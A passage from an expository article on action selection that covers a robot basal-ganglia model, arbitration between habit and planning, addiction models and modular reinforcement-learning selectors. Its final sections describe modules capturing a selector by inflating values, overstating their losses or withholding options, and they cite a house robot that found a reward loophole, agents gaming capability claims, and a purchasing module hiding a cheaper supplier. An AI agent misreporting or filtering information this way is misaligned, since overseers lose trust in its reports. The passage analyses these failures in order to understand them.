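The researchers call this repetition a "behavioural trap". It begins with the pick-up module's busy signal, which normally keeps that module in control while the robot can't sense the cylinder. The published formulas show how much the module depends on it. The table gives saliences for a robot with no fear and a hunger of 0.5, away from any walls or nest:

| Stage of the pick-up | Pick-up without busy signal | Pick-up with busy signal | Strongest rival |
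|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder detected, gripper empty | 0.70 | Not yet active | 0.23 (look for a wall) |
| Backing away, cylinder no longer detected | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.47 (look for a cylinder) |
| Cylinder gripped, arm still down | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.51 (look for a wall) |

Without its busy signal, the pick-up module would lose in the last two rows, and stopping then would waste the work already done.

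However, the module can send a busy signal only while it is selected. The signal depends on a clock inside the module that times its movements, and that clock runs only while the module receives feedback from the model's thalamus, which requires being selected. This prevents a module that isn't in control from using its busy signal to take over. But it also means that a brief fault in selection can cancel the signal that keeps the module selected.

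As the robot backed away, it stopped detecting the cylinder, and the salience of the cylinder-seeking module rose. Because the researchers had raised every salience, the selector released that module's brake while the pick-up module was still in control. In the model's thalamus, activity in a losing channel suppresses feedback to the winner, so the pick-up module lost its feedback, its clock reset and its busy signal stopped. With the extra 0.4, the pick-up module's salience in the middle row falls to 0.68, while the cylinder-seeking module's is 0.87. The cylinder-seeking module took control and drove the robot forward until it detected the cylinder again, and the cycle restarted.

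This is dithering, and it happened without any module sending a false signal. The robot was hungry and couldn't detect the cylinder, and the selector applied the rule that had worked in the earlier trials. Hysteresis, the usual remedy for dithering, was present but failed because the feedback that produces it was weakest when the robot most needed it.

### Too little or too much dopamine

In 2024, Prescott and colleagues varied the simulated dopamine in the same robot. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that makes neurons in the direct pathway more responsive to their inputs and neurons in the indirect pathway less responsive. The model multiplies inputs to the direct pathway by 1 + λ and inputs to the indirect pathway by 1 − λ, where λ (lambda) represents the background level of dopamine. At λ = 0.2, the setting in the 2006 study, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8. A higher λ makes every brake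 easier to release.

The researchers ran five 120-second trials at each of 18 levels of λ, 90 in all. A trial counted as a success if the robot found and followed a wall and later delivered a cylinder to the nest.

| Level of λ | Result of the five trials | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.12 | All failed | Slow movement; long stops at the lowest levels |
| 0.15 and 0.18 | Some succeeded | Some actions ended too early |
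| 0.20 to 0.28 | All succeeded | Clean selection and complete sequences |
| 0.31 and 0.34 | Some succeeded | Losing modules affected some movements |
| 0.37 | All succeeded | Some distortion, but not enough to prevent success |
| 0.40 and 0.43 | Some succeeded | Frequent switching; trouble gripping cylinders and following walls |
| 0.46 | All failed | The robot could not complete the foraging sequence |

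None of the 30 trials between 0.20 and 0.28 failed, so the researchers could be 95% confident that the true failure rate in this range was at most 10%. This is a useful result for a model, but a 10% failure rate would be unacceptable in many machines. At the six levels with mixed results, they ran another 26 trials to find out what separated success from failure.

With too little dopamine, the selector only partly released the winner's brake. At λ = 0.06, the robot stood still for an average of 14 seconds per trial despite having a reason to move, compared with about 2 seconds at intermediate levels. At λ = 0.03, it stood still for 38 seconds. Prescott and colleagues describe one run at 0.06 in which the robot crept towards a wall and stopped a few centimetres short. Its fear was falling and its hunger was rising, so the saliences for finding a wall and finding a cylinder had become nearly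 equal, and the selector released neither. This deadlock ended without any repair to the selector, but only when the robot's hunger had grown further.

Low dopamine also made the robot get stuck in another way. At λ = 0.12, it often gripped a cylinder but stopped the pick-up before raising its arm. The wall-seeking module then took control, registered the lowered arm as a nearby surface and turned the robot away from it, as it normally would from any surface. Because the arm turned with the robot, the robot kept circling until the trial ended. It failed to raise its arm in 80% of trials at λ = 0.12 and in half of the trials at λ = 0.15.

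With too much dopamine, the selector also released the brakes on losing modules. The effect depended on the movement the losing module commanded. At λ = 0.31, the wall-seeking module often began turning the robot while the pick-up module was still lifting the arm. This did no harm because the arm kept rising as the robot turned. In another trial at the same level, the cylinder-seeking module pushed the robot forward when it needed to back away, so the gripper repeatedly missed the cylinder. Because the robot never delivered anything, its hunger rose to the maximum and stayed there, which kept the saliences high and the interference going.

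To measure the harm from this interference, the researchers ran another 90 trials in which the winning module always got a gating signal of 1 and every other module got 0. At λ of 0.31 or more, the robot with this all-or-nothing rule switched from following walls to looking for cylinders after 45.4 seconds on average, compared with 31.7 seconds with the standard model. At λ of 0.40 and 0.43, the standard robot needed an average of 21.3 bouts of behaviour to complete one round of avoidance and foraging. The all-or-nothing robot needed 9.2, and the minimum was seven.

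The likely explanation is that the losing module changed what the robot sensed. While the robot was following a wall, a small leak of commands from the cylinder-seeking module pushed it slightly off course. The robot lost contact with the wall, so the salience of wall-following dropped and the cylinder-seeking module won without raising its own salience. Blocking the losing modules completely can therefore matter even when their influence on the wheels is small.

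The length of the search also mattered, because hunger grows as the robot searches. At λ = 0.15, the robot took longer to find its cylinder in successful trials (66.7 seconds on average) than in failed ones (52.0 seconds), because stronger hunger helped to release a stiff brake. At λ = 0.40 and 0.43, searches were shorter in successful trials, averaging 37.1 seconds compared with 63.3 in failed ones. Increasing the saliences can therefore help one faulty selector and make another worse.

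### How hard it is to interrupt

Hysteresis also changed with dopamine. Prescott and colleagues tested the model without the robot and measured how much salience a rival needed to take over from a module already in control. At the most extreme setting, the rival needed 176% of the controlling module's salience. The resistance was weaker at other settings, and it peaked at lower dopamine levels when the controlling module's salience was higher.

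In this model, the margin an interruption must overcome comes from feedback that depends on dopamine, the holder's salience and the activity of the other modules. An engineer who adds a fixed margin to a selector knows how strong an interruption has to be, but here one successful interruption is weak evidence that an equally urgent signal would get through under different conditions.

### Comparison with animals and patients

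The robot's slow movements and long stops resemble symptoms of Parkinson's disease, in which the striatum loses dopamine. The model also helps explain why some patients can move when they have a strong enough reason, because strong salience partly made up for low dopamine in the robot. Prescott and colleagues cite reports of patients who moved almost normally to escape a fire, and of patients who walked more easily with stripes painted on the floor. Rats that barely moved after losing dopamine could swim when researchers put them in icy water.

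The comparison is less exact for high dopamine. Rats given drugs that increase dopamine's effects switch between actions more often, and at high doses they repeat a few fragments of behaviour. The robot behaved similarly. But the model uses a single dopamine level for the whole striatum, leaves out the brief bursts of dopamine that follow unexpected events, and doesn't learn. Several faults could produce the same slow or repetitive behaviour, so the resemblance is only modest evidence that animals and patients have the same fault as the robot.

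### Do the basal ganglia choose, or set the pace?

Some neuroscientists think the brain chooses actions outside the basal ganglia. Dudman and Krakauer (2016) argue in *The basal ganglia: from motor commands to the control of vigor* that the basal ganglia mainly control the vigour of movements, such as their speed and size. On this view, a person with Parkinson's disease can choose to reach for a cup, but the movement is too slow and too small.

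In *Motor Sequences and the Basal Ganglia*, Desmurget and Turner (2010) temporarily silenced part of the basal ganglia's output in monkeys trained to make sequences of reaching movements. The monkeys could still perform the practised sequences, but their movements were slower and smaller. This result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the output acts as a brake on unwanted actions, because silencing it should then have released some of those actions and disrupted the sequences.

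Thura and Cisek (2017), in *The Basal Ganglia Do Not Select Reach Targets but Control the Urgency of Commitment*, looked for where the brain makes the choice. Their monkeys watched tokens jump one at a time from a central circle to one of two targets, and could guess at any time which target would end up with more. Neurons in the motor areas of the cortex followed the changing evidence for each target, but neurons in the globus pallidus did not, and began to distinguish between the targets only around the time the monkey committed to one. While the monkey was still deciding, the activity of some globus pallidus neurons changed steadily with time, as expected of a signal that pushes the animal to commit.

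Supporters of the selector hypothesis have several replies. Humphries and Gurney cite experiments showing that the striatum plays a causal role in decisions. They also describe Rafal Bogacz's demonstration that wiring like their model's could carry out a statistical procedure for choosing between options as evidence builds up. The rats that can't ignore a touch also support the hypothesis, because they seem to have lost the ability to refuse an action, not just control over its speed. A defender of the vigour view could answer that removing the inhibition makes the urge to orient so strong that any touch triggers the movement.

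The robot model also shows that selection and vigour are hard to separate. The gating signal multiplies a module's commands, so it determines both whether the module acts and how strongly. At low dopamine, the robot often picked a suitable action but carried it out too slowly. Evidence that damage or drugs reduce vigour therefore doesn't rule out a selector of this kind. Prescott and colleagues note, for example, that moderate doses of dopamine-blocking drugs make animals respond less often and less vigorously but leave their choice of goal intact.

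The two views differ on whether the basal ganglia treat the options differently before the animal commits. Suppose a monkey is preparing to reach either left or right. A signal that speeds up both reaches equally affects when the monkey moves but doesn't, by itself, change which option is ahead. If the signal speeds up only the left reach, it can make left win, which amounts to selection. Thura and Cisek's recordings favour the general signal, at least for well-practised choices between two similar reaches. They are weaker evidence about an animal choosing between eating and running away, where the competing systems lie further apart in the brain. Redgrave and colleagues proposed a central selector to resolve this kind of conflict.

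Where to look for a fault depends on whether the basal ganglia choose the action or only set the urgency of the choice. If they choose, an animal that picks the wrong action may have distorted saliences or inhibition that fails to hold that action back. If they only set the urgency, the same mistake could happen because a strong urgency signal forced the cortex to commit while it was still weighing the options. A weak signal could leave the animal undecided, even with good evidence for one option and no inhibition of it.

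## What happens when controllers are trusted by their own confidence?

A selector can give control to the module most likely to be right, rather than the one that supports its action most strongly. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain does this with two systems, one for habit and one for planning. Both systems pursue the same rewards, so the selector has no conflict of goals to settle. But it still relies on each system's estimate of its own certainty.

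### Habit and planning

The habit system stores one number, a Q-value, for each action in each situation. Researchers call it *model-free* because it has no model of what an action leads to. The planning system is *model-based*, meaning it learns which situation follows each action and works out an action's value by looking ahead at the consequences. Looking up a stored number is quick, whereas planning is slow and can go wrong at every step. But planning can use new information immediately.

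Experiments with rats can distinguish the habit system from the planning system. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever and then go to a tray for a food pellet. They then make the pellets unappealing, for example by pairing them with illness, and let the rat press the lever again without delivering any food. The habit system's value for the lever still reflects how attractive the pellets used to be, while the planning system predicts a pellet the rat no longer wants. After moderate training, rats press much less once the food is spoiled, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which researchers link to habit, press less even after extensive training, while rats with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex keep pressing after only moderate training.

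### Why control passes to habit

Daw and colleagues measure a system's uncertainty by the variance of its estimate, meaning how widely the plausible values are spread given the evidence. This variance does not include randomness in the outcomes themselves. If a lever is known to pay off exactly half the time, the result of the next press is unpredictable, but the lever's value is not uncertain. For each action, the selector uses the estimate with the smaller variance, even if the other estimate is higher. It then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen.

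In the simulations, the planning system starts out more certain than the habit system because it makes better use of limited experience. Finding food in the tray immediately changes the value that the planning system gives to every action that leads there. The habit system updates values one step at a time, working back from the food, so the lever's value improves only after the tray's value has.

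Practice makes both systems more certain, but Daw and colleagues assume that each step of looking ahead adds noise that practice can't remove. The lever is two steps from the food, so this noise eventually exceeds the habit system's remaining uncertainty, and habit takes over. Planning keeps control for the tray, which is one step away. It also keeps control when a lever and a chain produce two different foods, because the same amount of experience is spread over more actions. Rats show a similar pattern, although the evidence about the tray is weaker.

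The result depends on the assumed noise. A brain using this rule would need some way to know how large its own planning errors are.

### A confident mistake

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor or a lift. Its habit system relies on the robot's own trips, and the robot has arrived on time on 80 of 100 trips along the corridor. This morning, building work cut the true chance of arriving on time that way to 0.30. The planning system has reports from ten other robots that have used the corridor since then, and three of them arrived on time. Both systems correctly estimate a 0.60 chance of arriving on time by lift.

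Each system starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common way to represent having no evidence. With a successes and b failures, including those two, the estimate is a/(a + b) and the variance is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)).

| System | a and b | Estimate for corridor | Variance | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 81 and 21 | 0.79 | 0.0016 | 0.24 |
| Planning | 4 and 8 | 0.33 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

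The selector uses the habit system's 0.79 and sends the robot down the corridor, which is half as likely as the lift to get it there on time. Daw and colleagues mention a softer rule that averages the two estimates, weighting each by its certainty. If each estimate's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, the average is 0.75 and the robot still takes the corridor.

This is capture, even though the habit system does not exaggerate its confidence the way a module in an artificial agent might. Its arithmetic is correct, but it counts trips from before the building work as evidence about the corridor as it is now. More of those old trips would increase its confidence without improving its accuracy.

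One remedy is to give older observations less weight, as both systems in the 2005 model do on the assumption that values can change. If the robot's habit system counted only its last five corridor trips, four of them on time, its variance would be 0.026, so the planning system would win and the robot would take the lift. But the right rate of forgetting depends on how often the world changes, and in a building that rarely changes, the robot would be discarding good evidence.

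### Judging reliability by surprise

*Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) looked for signals in the human brain that track how reliable planning and habit are. People in a scanner made two choices in a row to reach tokens worth money. Sometimes any token counted, and sometimes only tokens of one colour did, which favoured planning. The experiment also varied how predictable the result of each choice was. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the front of the brain, tracked the reliability of both systems. When planning was in control, this activity was negatively linked to activity in areas that carry habit values, which suggests that the selector works by holding habit back.

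This study measures reliability by a system's recent prediction errors rather than its own variance. The habit system errs when a reward differs from its prediction, and the planning system errs when an action leads to a situation it didn't predict. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* uses a simple version. After each outcome, the average error Ω changes by η(|δ| − Ω), where δ is the latest error and η sets how quickly old errors fade. If the largest possible error is 1, reliability is 1 − Ω.

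This measure would detect the delivery robot's mistake. The habit system's estimate is 0.79, so its error is 0.21 when the robot is on time and 0.79 when it is late. Before the building work, its average error was about 0.33, giving a reliability of 0.67. If the robot kept using the corridor and the estimate stayed the same, reliability would fall towards 0.38.

However, unlike variance, this measure doesn't separate chance from ignorance. A system whose estimate matches the lift's true chance of 0.60 still has an average error of 0.48, so its reliability is 0.52. If a third route always made the robot late, a system that predicted this would score 1. A selector that favoured the higher score could therefore choose a system that reliably predicts failure. The two systems' errors also measure different things, and putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable.

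A follow-up by the same group, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019), found the same brain signals, and activity in the region most closely followed the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) found overlapping activity when people weighed what they had learned from others against their own experience.

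Scans can't show that this region makes the choice, and interventions are also hard to interpret. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, temporarily disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex, which made people rely more on habit. But the disruption would have the same effect if it weakened the planning system instead of the selector.

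### The cost of planning

Many studies of human planning use the *two-step task*. A person first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a yellow one 30% of the time, and these odds are reversed for right. The person then makes a second choice, which may bring a reward, and the chances of reward change slowly over time. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on yellow and gets a reward. The habit system would favour left next time because left came before the reward, while the planning system would favour right because right usually leads to yellow.

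In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both habit and planning. Signals in the ventral striatum, which the researchers had expected to reflect habit alone, also reflected both, in about the same proportions as the choices did. This is hard to reconcile with a selector that picks one of two separate systems.

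On a rival account, control depends on whether planning is worth the effort. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed that planning hardly raises a person's earnings in the original task. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) tested the account by multiplying the points at stake on some trials. People planned more when the stakes were high, but only in a version of the task in which planning earned more. If planning adds 0.1 points and the effort is equivalent to losing 0.2, habit is the better choice. If the points count five times as much, planning adds 0.5 and is worth the effort.

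On this account, the selector can be right to reject the more accurate system. But it has to estimate what planning would add before any planning happens. An earlier account of this kind, *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), simplifies this estimate by assuming that the planning system has perfect information, and acknowledges that the selector will sometimes choose irrationally when that assumption is false.

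*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) suggests that a simple tendency to repeat earlier actions could look like a calculated move away from planning. If so, people may not be comparing costs and benefits at all. The tendency would require only a counter that goes up by one each time they take an action.

### Does the two-step task separate the systems?

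*A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that small changes to the task can make a purely model-free program produce the pattern that researchers usually take as evidence of planning. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) also showed that a program that only plans can appear to mix planning with habit if it has the wrong model of the task. Many participants misunderstood the task, and people who got fuller instructions showed little or no sign of habit.

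These results weaken the case that people's two-step choices reveal a contest between two systems. They matter less for the rats, whose behaviour changed with training and with damage to specific parts of the brain. Lee and colleagues used a different task, but their measures of reliability assume the same two systems. If people are switching between several models of the task, the reliability signals may reflect confidence in a model rather than arbitration between habit and planning.

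### Addiction as a possible case of capture

In the delivery robot, the habit system's estimate was out of date because the world had changed. A drug could do something worse by corrupting the signal the system uses to learn what an action is worth. Redish (2004) modeled this in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. The model treats bursts of dopamine as a prediction error from which the brain learns, whereas Prescott and colleagues treated dopamine as a background setting of the selector, which they varied in their robot.

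For an action that leads straight to a reward R, the error is δ = R − V, where V is the action's current value. Learning adds a fraction of δ to V. When V reaches R, the error is zero and learning stops. Redish assumed that a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel:

δ = max(R − V + D, D)

Redish's simulations used R = 1 and D = 0.025. If learning adds a tenth of the error each time, the value of an ordinary reward settles at 1.0. The drug's value also climbs to 1.0, but then grows by 0.0025 with every dose, so another 400 doses take it to 2.0. This continued growth depends on the "max", because the drug's value would settle at 1.025 if D were just added to the ordinary error.

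A selector that picks the option with the highest value will eventually choose the drug over a larger natural reward, even though it is working as designed. Judging the system's reliability by its recent errors would hardly help, because a constant error of 0.025 gives a reliability of 0.975. The system would seem almost perfectly reliable while its value for the drug kept rising. However, Redish's model has only one learning system, so it describes capture only if that system competes with others for control.

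*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener, but chose saccharin when offered both. Redish explains this by proposing that the two tests engage different systems, which value cocaine differently. But people also plan how to get drugs, and someone who robs a shop to pay for them is not acting out of habit.

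### The blocking experiments

Redish's model predicts that *blocking* should not occur when the reward is a drug. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and then gets food after the tone and a light together, it learns little about the light because it already expects the food. In the model, a drug always produces a positive prediction error, so an animal given a drug instead of food should learn about the light as well.

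Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) describes their experiment. One group of rats first learned to associate a tone with cocaine, while the other got cocaine without the tone. Both groups then got cocaine with the tone and a light. Only the second group learned to associate the light with cocaine. Contrary to the prediction, the tone had blocked learning about the light in the first group.

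A second prediction also failed. The model implies that every dose should increase the value of the lever that delivers it, even if the dose is smaller than before. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one and reduced the dose from the other. Redish concedes that the results didn't fit the model.

Redish replies that only some animals come to overvalue drugs, just as only some people who take them do. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) provide the main support in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, where they tested food and nicotine. They argued that nicotine was a fairer test than cocaine because nicotine increases bursts of dopamine activity, whereas cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and tends to quieten the neurons that release it. They then measured the share of each rat's lever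 presses on the lever that switched on the second cue, with 0.50 meaning no preference.

| Reward | First cue had not predicted it | First cue had predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The rats showed blocking with food but not with nicotine. However, neither nicotine group had clearly learned about the second cue, so there was little learning to block. These figures are not enough to support Redish's summary that most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine.

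The seven rats that responded most to the first nicotine cue fit Redish's reply best. Their share for the second cue was 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the rats that responded least. But the group is small, and the same lever was active in both tests, so a rat that preferred that side would score highly on both. Rats that got food showed no such link between the two scores, which is some evidence against a side preference. Redish's reply remains plausible but poorly tested.

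Capture doesn't require values to grow without limit, which Redish never expected in a real brain. Dezfouli and colleagues changed the model so that repeated drug use raises the baseline the brain measures rewards against. The error then shrinks, blocking occurs and the drug's value stays finite. The simulated animal still ends up pressing for the drug despite a severe shock, because a finite value can be high enough to outweigh the punishment.

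### What an independent check requires

A selector could record both controllers' predictions of the same event and compare them with the outcome, instead of relying on each controller's confidence. If the delivery robot uses the corridor, the habit system's predictions will have an average squared error of 0.45 and the planning system's will have one of 0.21. Luck contributes the same 0.21 to both errors, so it can't make one system look worse than the other. Surprise-based reliability lacks this advantage because it scores each system on different events.

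The outcome also has to come from a source that neither controller can alter. A clock at the delivery point would work for the robot. In Redish's model, the drug changes the signal that should reveal the mistake, so a longer record of that signal wouldn't help. The selector would need a separate measure, such as the animal's weight or health.

A controller can make accurate predictions and still give bad advice, as in the example of the route that always makes the robot late. To judge advice, the selector has to compare the results of following each controller, which means sometimes following the one it trusts less. A robot that always takes the lift will not find out for itself that the corridor has reopened. An occasional late delivery is worth accepting for this information, but a machine that could injure someone may need to get it from a simulation or from other machines' records.

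Such a selector needs the agent's goal and a way to measure it, which is much more information than one salience per module. It could still fail just after the world changes, when the controller with the best record may be the one whose experience no longer applies.

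## How can a module capture the selector?

Most selectors apply a rule to the numbers that modules send, and never compare a module's advice with what happens afterwards. A module can capture such a selector by sending larger numbers than its rivals, overstating how much it would lose without control, or shaping the information the selector uses to decide.

### Larger numbers

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed a simple way to build an agent from modules with separate goals. Each module learns from its own reward and sends the selector a Q-value for every possible action. The selector adds these up for each action and picks the action with the largest sum. As in DAMN's voting, the chosen action can be a compromise that no module ranks first.

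The sum, like a comparison of saliences, needs a common scale. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) gives an example with a rabbit, food to its right and a wolf between the two. The FindFood module gets a reward of 1.0 for food and −0.1 for each step without it. The AvoidWolf module gets −1.0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for each step without meeting it. Both use a discount factor of 0.9.

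FindFood's value for going right assumes one step without food and then a meal, which gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.80. Its value for going left assumes the rabbit turns back on the next step, which gives −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.62. (The dissertation prints 0.72, an error that doesn't affect the choice.) For AvoidWolf, going right is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.40, and going left is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

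| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| AvoidWolf | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| **Sum** | **0.40** | **1.57** |
| FindFood with rewards multiplied by ten | 8.00 | 6.20 |
| AvoidWolf, unchanged | −0.40 | 0.95 |
| **New sum** | **7.60** | **7.15** |

With the original rewards, the rabbit goes left and escapes. With FindFood's rewards multiplied by ten, it goes right and the wolf eats it.

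A module's influence on the selector depends on the gap between its Q-values. FindFood prefers right by 0.18 and AvoidWolf prefers left by 1.35, so FindFood determines the selector's choice once its rewards are more than 7.5 times as large. Testing FindFood on its own would not reveal the problem, because scaling up all its rewards by the same factor leaves its highest-valued action unchanged in every situation.

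Different discount factors can also cause a tenfold mismatch, because a reward of 0.1 on every step is worth 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

Rescaling each module's Q-values so that its best action scores 1 and its worst scores 0 cancels the tenfold change, but it also removes the information that meeting the wolf matters more than a late meal. In the example, both actions then get a total of 1.

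### The rabbit and the wolf

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested the problem in a small grid world. The rabbit moves one square at a time. When it eats, new food appears elsewhere, and when the wolf eats the rabbit, the rabbit reappears elsewhere. FindFood had the same rewards as in the example, and AvoidWolf got −1.0 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. The researchers scored each step separately from either module's rewards, giving the rabbit 1.0 if it ate, 0 if it met the wolf and 0.5 otherwise.

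They first trained an additive selector with these rewards. Then they multiplied AvoidWolf's rewards by ten, to imitate a programmer swapping in a module written by someone else, and trained the selector again. The average score settled at a clearly lower level, which they show as a curve without figures.

This time the safety module had the larger numbers. Simpkins and Isbell expect an additive selector to favour AvoidWolf here, almost to the exclusion of FindFood. A rabbit that always escaped and never ate would score 0.5 per step, so with this kind of capture the rabbit misses meals but survives. A designer who gives a safety module very large rewards as a precaution may get an agent that does little besides avoid danger.

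Simpkins and Isbell's own selector, Arbi-Q, does not use the modules' Q-values. It is a reinforcement learner whose actions are "obey FindFood" and "obey AvoidWolf", and it learns from a separate reward for the agent as a whole. In Simpkins's example, obeying FindFood has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.50 to the selector, because the wolf eats the rabbit on the next step. Obeying AvoidWolf has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Scaling up FindFood's rewards by any amount does not change either value.

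In the grid world, Arbi-Q scored about as well as the additive selector did with matching rewards, and the tenfold change did not affect it. This is good evidence that a selector can be immune to differences in scale, at least in a very small world with two modules.

The drawback of this immunity is that Arbi-Q cannot find a compromise, because it always carries out one module's favourite action. In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of selector with neural networks on a similar rabbit game, a racetrack game and the Atari game Qbert. Arbi-Q again coped with mismatched scales, but it learned slowly and settled on poor strategies. In their rabbit game the predator is almost always close behind, so giving FindFood full control for even one step can kill the rabbit, but if AvoidWolf stays in control, the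 rabbit doesn't eat.

Gupta and colleagues' selector uses a separate reward for the whole agent to learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each situation, then adds up the weighted Q-values. A weight of 0.1 on FindFood would undo the tenfold change in the example and still allow compromises. This selector did best when the scales differed, although the people running the test had designed the winner, as in Tyrrell's and Bryson's comparisons.

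### Who guarantees the separate reward?

In Arbi-Q, the programmer writes the selector's reward by hand, and nothing in the method checks it. Simpkins and Isbell concede that it's "not obvious" how to write this reward. They suggest asking why the agent should find food or avoid wolves at all, or imagining the score in a video game.

Arbi-Q's reward, called LiveLongProsper, uses the same numbers as the score. A step on which the wolf eats the rabbit and a step on which the rabbit finds food add up to 1.0, the same as two uneventful steps. The reward therefore treats one meal as making up for one death. That may suit a game in which the rabbit comes back to life, but it would be a terrible rule for an agent that can't be replaced, and Arbi-Q would learn it just as well.

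A mistake in this reward can be hard to foresee. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) mentions accidentally designing a reward for a simulated house robot under which the best strategy was to jump in and out of its charging plug non-stop. The fault in that case was in the reward, not in a module that had captured the selector, so replacing a module would not have helped.

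Capture becomes possible again if a module can influence the reward signal. If FindFood could trigger the "food eaten" signal without food, Arbi-Q would learn to select FindFood all the time. Arbi-Q's guarantee therefore depends on a person writing a suitable reward and on a measurement that no module can alter, like the clock at the delivery point in the robot example.

### Claims about what a module would lose

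Humphrys wanted modules to settle conflicts without a separate reward. In *W-learning*, each module proposes its preferred action and a number, W, that estimates how much the module will lose if the selector chooses a different action. The selector chooses the action with the highest W.

Modules learn their W from experience. Suppose the agent is in situation x and module i proposes action aᵢ, but another module wins. The agent ends up in situation y, and module i gets reward rᵢ. Module i then moves its W towards

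Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ maxᵦ Qᵢ(y, b)),

where the last term is the value, to module i, of the best action b in the new situation. The formula subtracts what the module got from what it expected to get with its own action.

Humphrys illustrates the rule with two modules and two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module A's Q-value | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Module B's Q-value | 0 | 0.9 |

A selector that follows the highest Q-value picks action 1, for a combined value of 1.1. W-learning instead picks action 2, for a combined value of 1.9, because module B would lose 0.9 from action 1, while module A would lose only 0.1 from action 2. The rule lets a module that would lose a lot override one that would lose little.

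Suppose module A starts with a W of 5. It wins, and because only losing modules update their W, its W stays at 5. Module B's W rises only to 0.9, so A keeps winning. Humphrys recognised that a leader with an unfairly high W "will never be challenged", and started every W at zero or a random negative number to prevent this. He couldn't update the winner as well, because a module loses nothing while the selector chooses its action. Its W would fall until another module took over, and the contest would never end.

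The starting values protect against an unlucky start, but not against a module that can set its own W. A selector could test the leader by occasionally overruling it and measuring its loss, which would bring module A's W down towards 0.1. But the measurement uses module A's own rewards and Q-values. If these were ten times as large, the measured loss would be 1.0, higher than module B's 0.9, so module A would still win after being tested.

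Humphrys used this effect deliberately, making modules stronger or weaker by changing the size of their rewards. He compared several selectors in a simulated house robot that had to vacuum dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and recharge. The robot received one overall score for the whole job. For example, it gained 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, and lost 1 for getting in the family's way.

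| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner without modules | 6.285 |
| Hand-written strict ranking of goals | 8.612 |
| W-learning, with each module using only its own senses | 13.446 |
| Selector that learns from the overall score which module to obey | 13.641 |
| W-learning, with each module using the full situation | 14.871 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

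In *negotiated W-learning*, modules calculate their losses before the agent acts. One module proposes an action, and each of the others calculates its loss as the Q-value of its own best action minus that of the proposed one. The module with the largest loss takes the lead if its loss exceeds the current leader's, and the process repeats until the leader no longer changes. With eight modules, this took 2.3 rounds on average. The method works only if modules can evaluate each other's actions, which these modules could do because they all chose from the same nine moves.

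Humphrys concluded that selfish modules are justified, since they mostly outscored the selector that learned from the overall score. That selector works much like Arbi-Q. But the comparison was uneven. The selfish methods had eight modules, and an evolutionary search had adjusted the sizes of their rewards to maximise the robot's overall score, while the learned selector had five modules with fixed rewards. The search had in effect used the overall score to set how strongly each module competed for control. The results therefore show how well selfish modules can work when their claims are tuned to benefit the whole robot, but not what happens when a module's claims serve only itself.

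Systems in which AI agents bid for work face the same problem when a coordinator can judge them only by their bids. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for finding failures in companies' multi-agent systems, lists the gaming of capability claims as a risk. It calls for work to be routed by attested capability rather than on an agent's word alone.

### Control over options

Suppose a purchasing agent's search module finds five suppliers, including one that charges £600, but sends the selector only two, with prices of £900 and £950. The selector correctly picks the cheaper of the two. Every number it received was true and on the right scale. The module could also send all five but describe only the drawbacks of the £600 supplier.

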